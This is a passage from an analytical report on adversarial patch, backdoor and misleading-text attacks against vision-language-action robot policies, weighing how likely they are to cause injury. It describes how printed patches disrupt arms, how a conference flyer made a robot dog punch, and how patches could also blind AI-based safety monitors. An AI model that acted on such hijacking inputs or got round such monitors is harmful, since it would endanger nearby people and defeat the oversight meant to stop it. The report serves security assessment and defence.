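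Even stopping can do damage if the robot is holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a policy, and counts physical incidents separately from the attack's success. An incident occurs, for example, if an object the robot is not holding ends up more than 10 cm below its starting height, or if a bystander object moves more than 5 cm or tilts more than 45 degrees. A stop counts as safe only if the hand stays within 3 cm of where it was and causes no incident. Patch studies could adopt these thresholds to score an arm that freezes differently from one that drops a pan.

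*ANNIE* (2025) comes closest to measuring danger to people. It defines hazards using ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, and designs attacks to cause those hazards rather than just lower task accuracy. By contrast, Wang and colleagues did not measure collisions, contact forces or hand speeds in their 100 trials on the UR10e.

The danger also depends on what the robot is handling, since a small error with a knife or a pan of hot oil can do more harm than a large one with a sponge. *One Patch, Many Policies* distinguishes attacks that cause a chosen kind of movement error from attacks that disrupt the handling of a chosen object.

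### Where these robots work in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the model controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job.

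The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but the trial was only a proof of concept. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the tasks took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. A 96% success rate is one failure in 25 without any attack, so a plant that uses such a robot already has to handle failed picks. If a patch raised the failure rate to one in two, the increase would soon be noticeable.

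Companies are planning more factory work for robots. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would work with DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models on its Atlas humanoids, starting in the car industry.

An attacker would have trouble getting access to these models. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) offered its VLA only to early-access partners, although developers could use its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google AI Studio. Querying the reasoning model doesn't reveal the VLA's movement commands, and none of the patch studies described so far tested whether an attack on a reasoning model could transfer to a VLA. The weights of Google's Gemini models are also closed, so an attacker can't download a model that the VLA was built from, as they can for OpenVLA.

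Other robots are more exposed because anyone can download OpenVLA, π0 or π0.5, and laboratories and small companies can run them with few changes. Private policies may also share a weakness with the public model they were built from, as *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* argues, although its attack, which worked on UniVLA, hardly worked at all on π0.5.

A humanoid's cameras move with it, so a patch on a wall or a bin may soon leave their view, as can happen with a wrist camera.

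### Speed limits, force limits and fences

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both the robot and its surroundings. Robots commonly work inside a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. When a person has to be inside the fence to program the robot manually, the standard limits the speed of the robot's hand to 25 cm per second.

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of contact between people and robots that share a space. The limit depends on the body part, with 140 newtons allowed for squeezing a hand or finger and 65 newtons for the face. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated much of this specification.

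In a well-designed installation, a safety controller separate from the policy enforces limits such as a maximum speed. It stops an arm that moves too fast, whether the command came from a patch, a software bug or an ordinary error. Wang and colleagues mention speed and force limits and safety zones but argue that these mainly address naturally occurring hazards, whereas an attacker can search for malicious actions. Their objection is fair for safeguards that predict what a robot will normally do, but weaker for hard limits, which apply regardless of the cause.

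The policy may limit the arm's speed. A patch can't make OpenVLA command a larger step than its bins cover. If the bins span −2.5 to +2.5 cm on each axis and the policy sends six commands per second, the hand averages at most 15 cm per second along one axis and 26 cm per second diagonally. The diagonal speed is close to the limit for programming a robot by hand. A policy that sends 50 commands per second could move the arm much faster, and π0 has no fixed bins to limit its output.

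Slow movements can still be dangerous. A force limit that protects a hand from a blunt gripper does not make a knife safe, and the patches by Huang and colleagues sometimes made a real arm pick up a knife. Small research and hobby arms also often lack a certified safety controller. The UR10e is designed for work near people and has built-in force and speed limits, but Wang and colleagues do not report how they set those limits or whether any stopped the arm.

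Safeguards that use AI are less independent. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the older Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares its protections to layers of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The models are designed to stop the robot when a person enters its working area, but the company cautions that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A patch that disrupted the model's view of the scene might also prevent the model from detecting the person.

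The guard that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built for *RedVLA* has a similar weakness. It lowered the rate of unsafe events by up to 59.5%, but it monitors the policy's internal representations, which many patches disrupt, so it would need a separate test against patches.

DeepMind has also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. Neither figure applies to Gemini Robotics 2.5, and the benchmark tests deceptive instructions, so it provides no evidence about patches.

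### A flyer that made a robot dog punch

VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, demonstrated another kind of attack at a conference in Taiwan in 2026. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a robot dog that VicOne had trained to make a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, and to take a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. A researcher then laid a conference flyer over the woman's picture, and the dog started punching. The flyer included large, bold text about combat stances, battle readiness and detecting hostility.

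The flyer used readable words instead of an optimised pattern. Text attacks may not need gradients or thousands of queries, but anyone passing by can read the message. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes work led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie in which misleading text in the surroundings took over autonomous systems' decisions.

The demonstration is a vendor's showcase that illustrates the threat but does not measure it. VicOne trained the model itself and taught it the punch in advance. The flyer also covered part of the picture that should have produced a heart, and iThome does not mention a test using a flyer with neutral text or say how many times the trick worked.

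### Recorded incidents and easier attacks

None of the patch studies discussed so far documents a malicious patch attack on a robot in ordinary use. When VicOne's chief executive gave iThome an overview of the previous 18 months in robot security, the examples of attacks on AI models were all research papers. This is limited evidence, because neither the studies nor a vendor's overview is a systematic search for incidents. A company might not publicise an attack, or might mistake it for ordinary unreliability.

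The same overview includes more conventional weaknesses. One, UniPwn, let attackers take full control of several Unitree robots over Bluetooth. An attacker with that much control can command the robot's movements directly, without needing to fool the camera. A patch requires no connection to the robot and leaves no trace in a network log, but a person who wants to hurt someone with a robot may well find a software flaw more dependable.

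### How pressing the threat is

Wang and colleagues call their results a "pressing security concern" and write that the real arm's erratic movements pose significant risks to people. Their strongest evidence is that a printed patch disrupted a real arm, and later trials on other arms found higher failure rates. An attacker can also choose the most vulnerable robot and the worst moment, so someone working beside a robot with public weights and no force limit could be in danger even if the average risk is low. If many robots run the same policy, one pattern might work on all of them.

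There are also good reasons to expect fewer injuries than the failure rates suggest. The best-known factory trials use private models, and an attacker has to put a conspicuous print in the right place. Many errors merely stop the arm or make it miss, and fences and force limits work regardless of what the policy outputs. These protections are weakest outside factories. According to iThome, a robot that uses generative AI already moves through the corridors of a care centre in central Taiwan and talks with patients, which it could not do behind a fence. iThome does not describe it as a VLA-controlled arm, but a robot arm working there would depend much more on its own force limits.

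For robots at work today, sabotage therefore seems a more realistic concern than injury. A patch that stops an arm can delay a production line or ruin goods even if every safeguard works. To judge the risk of injury, researchers would have to repeat the printed-patch trials with a force sensor on a dummy hand, record how fast the arm moves, and count how often the safety controller stops it.
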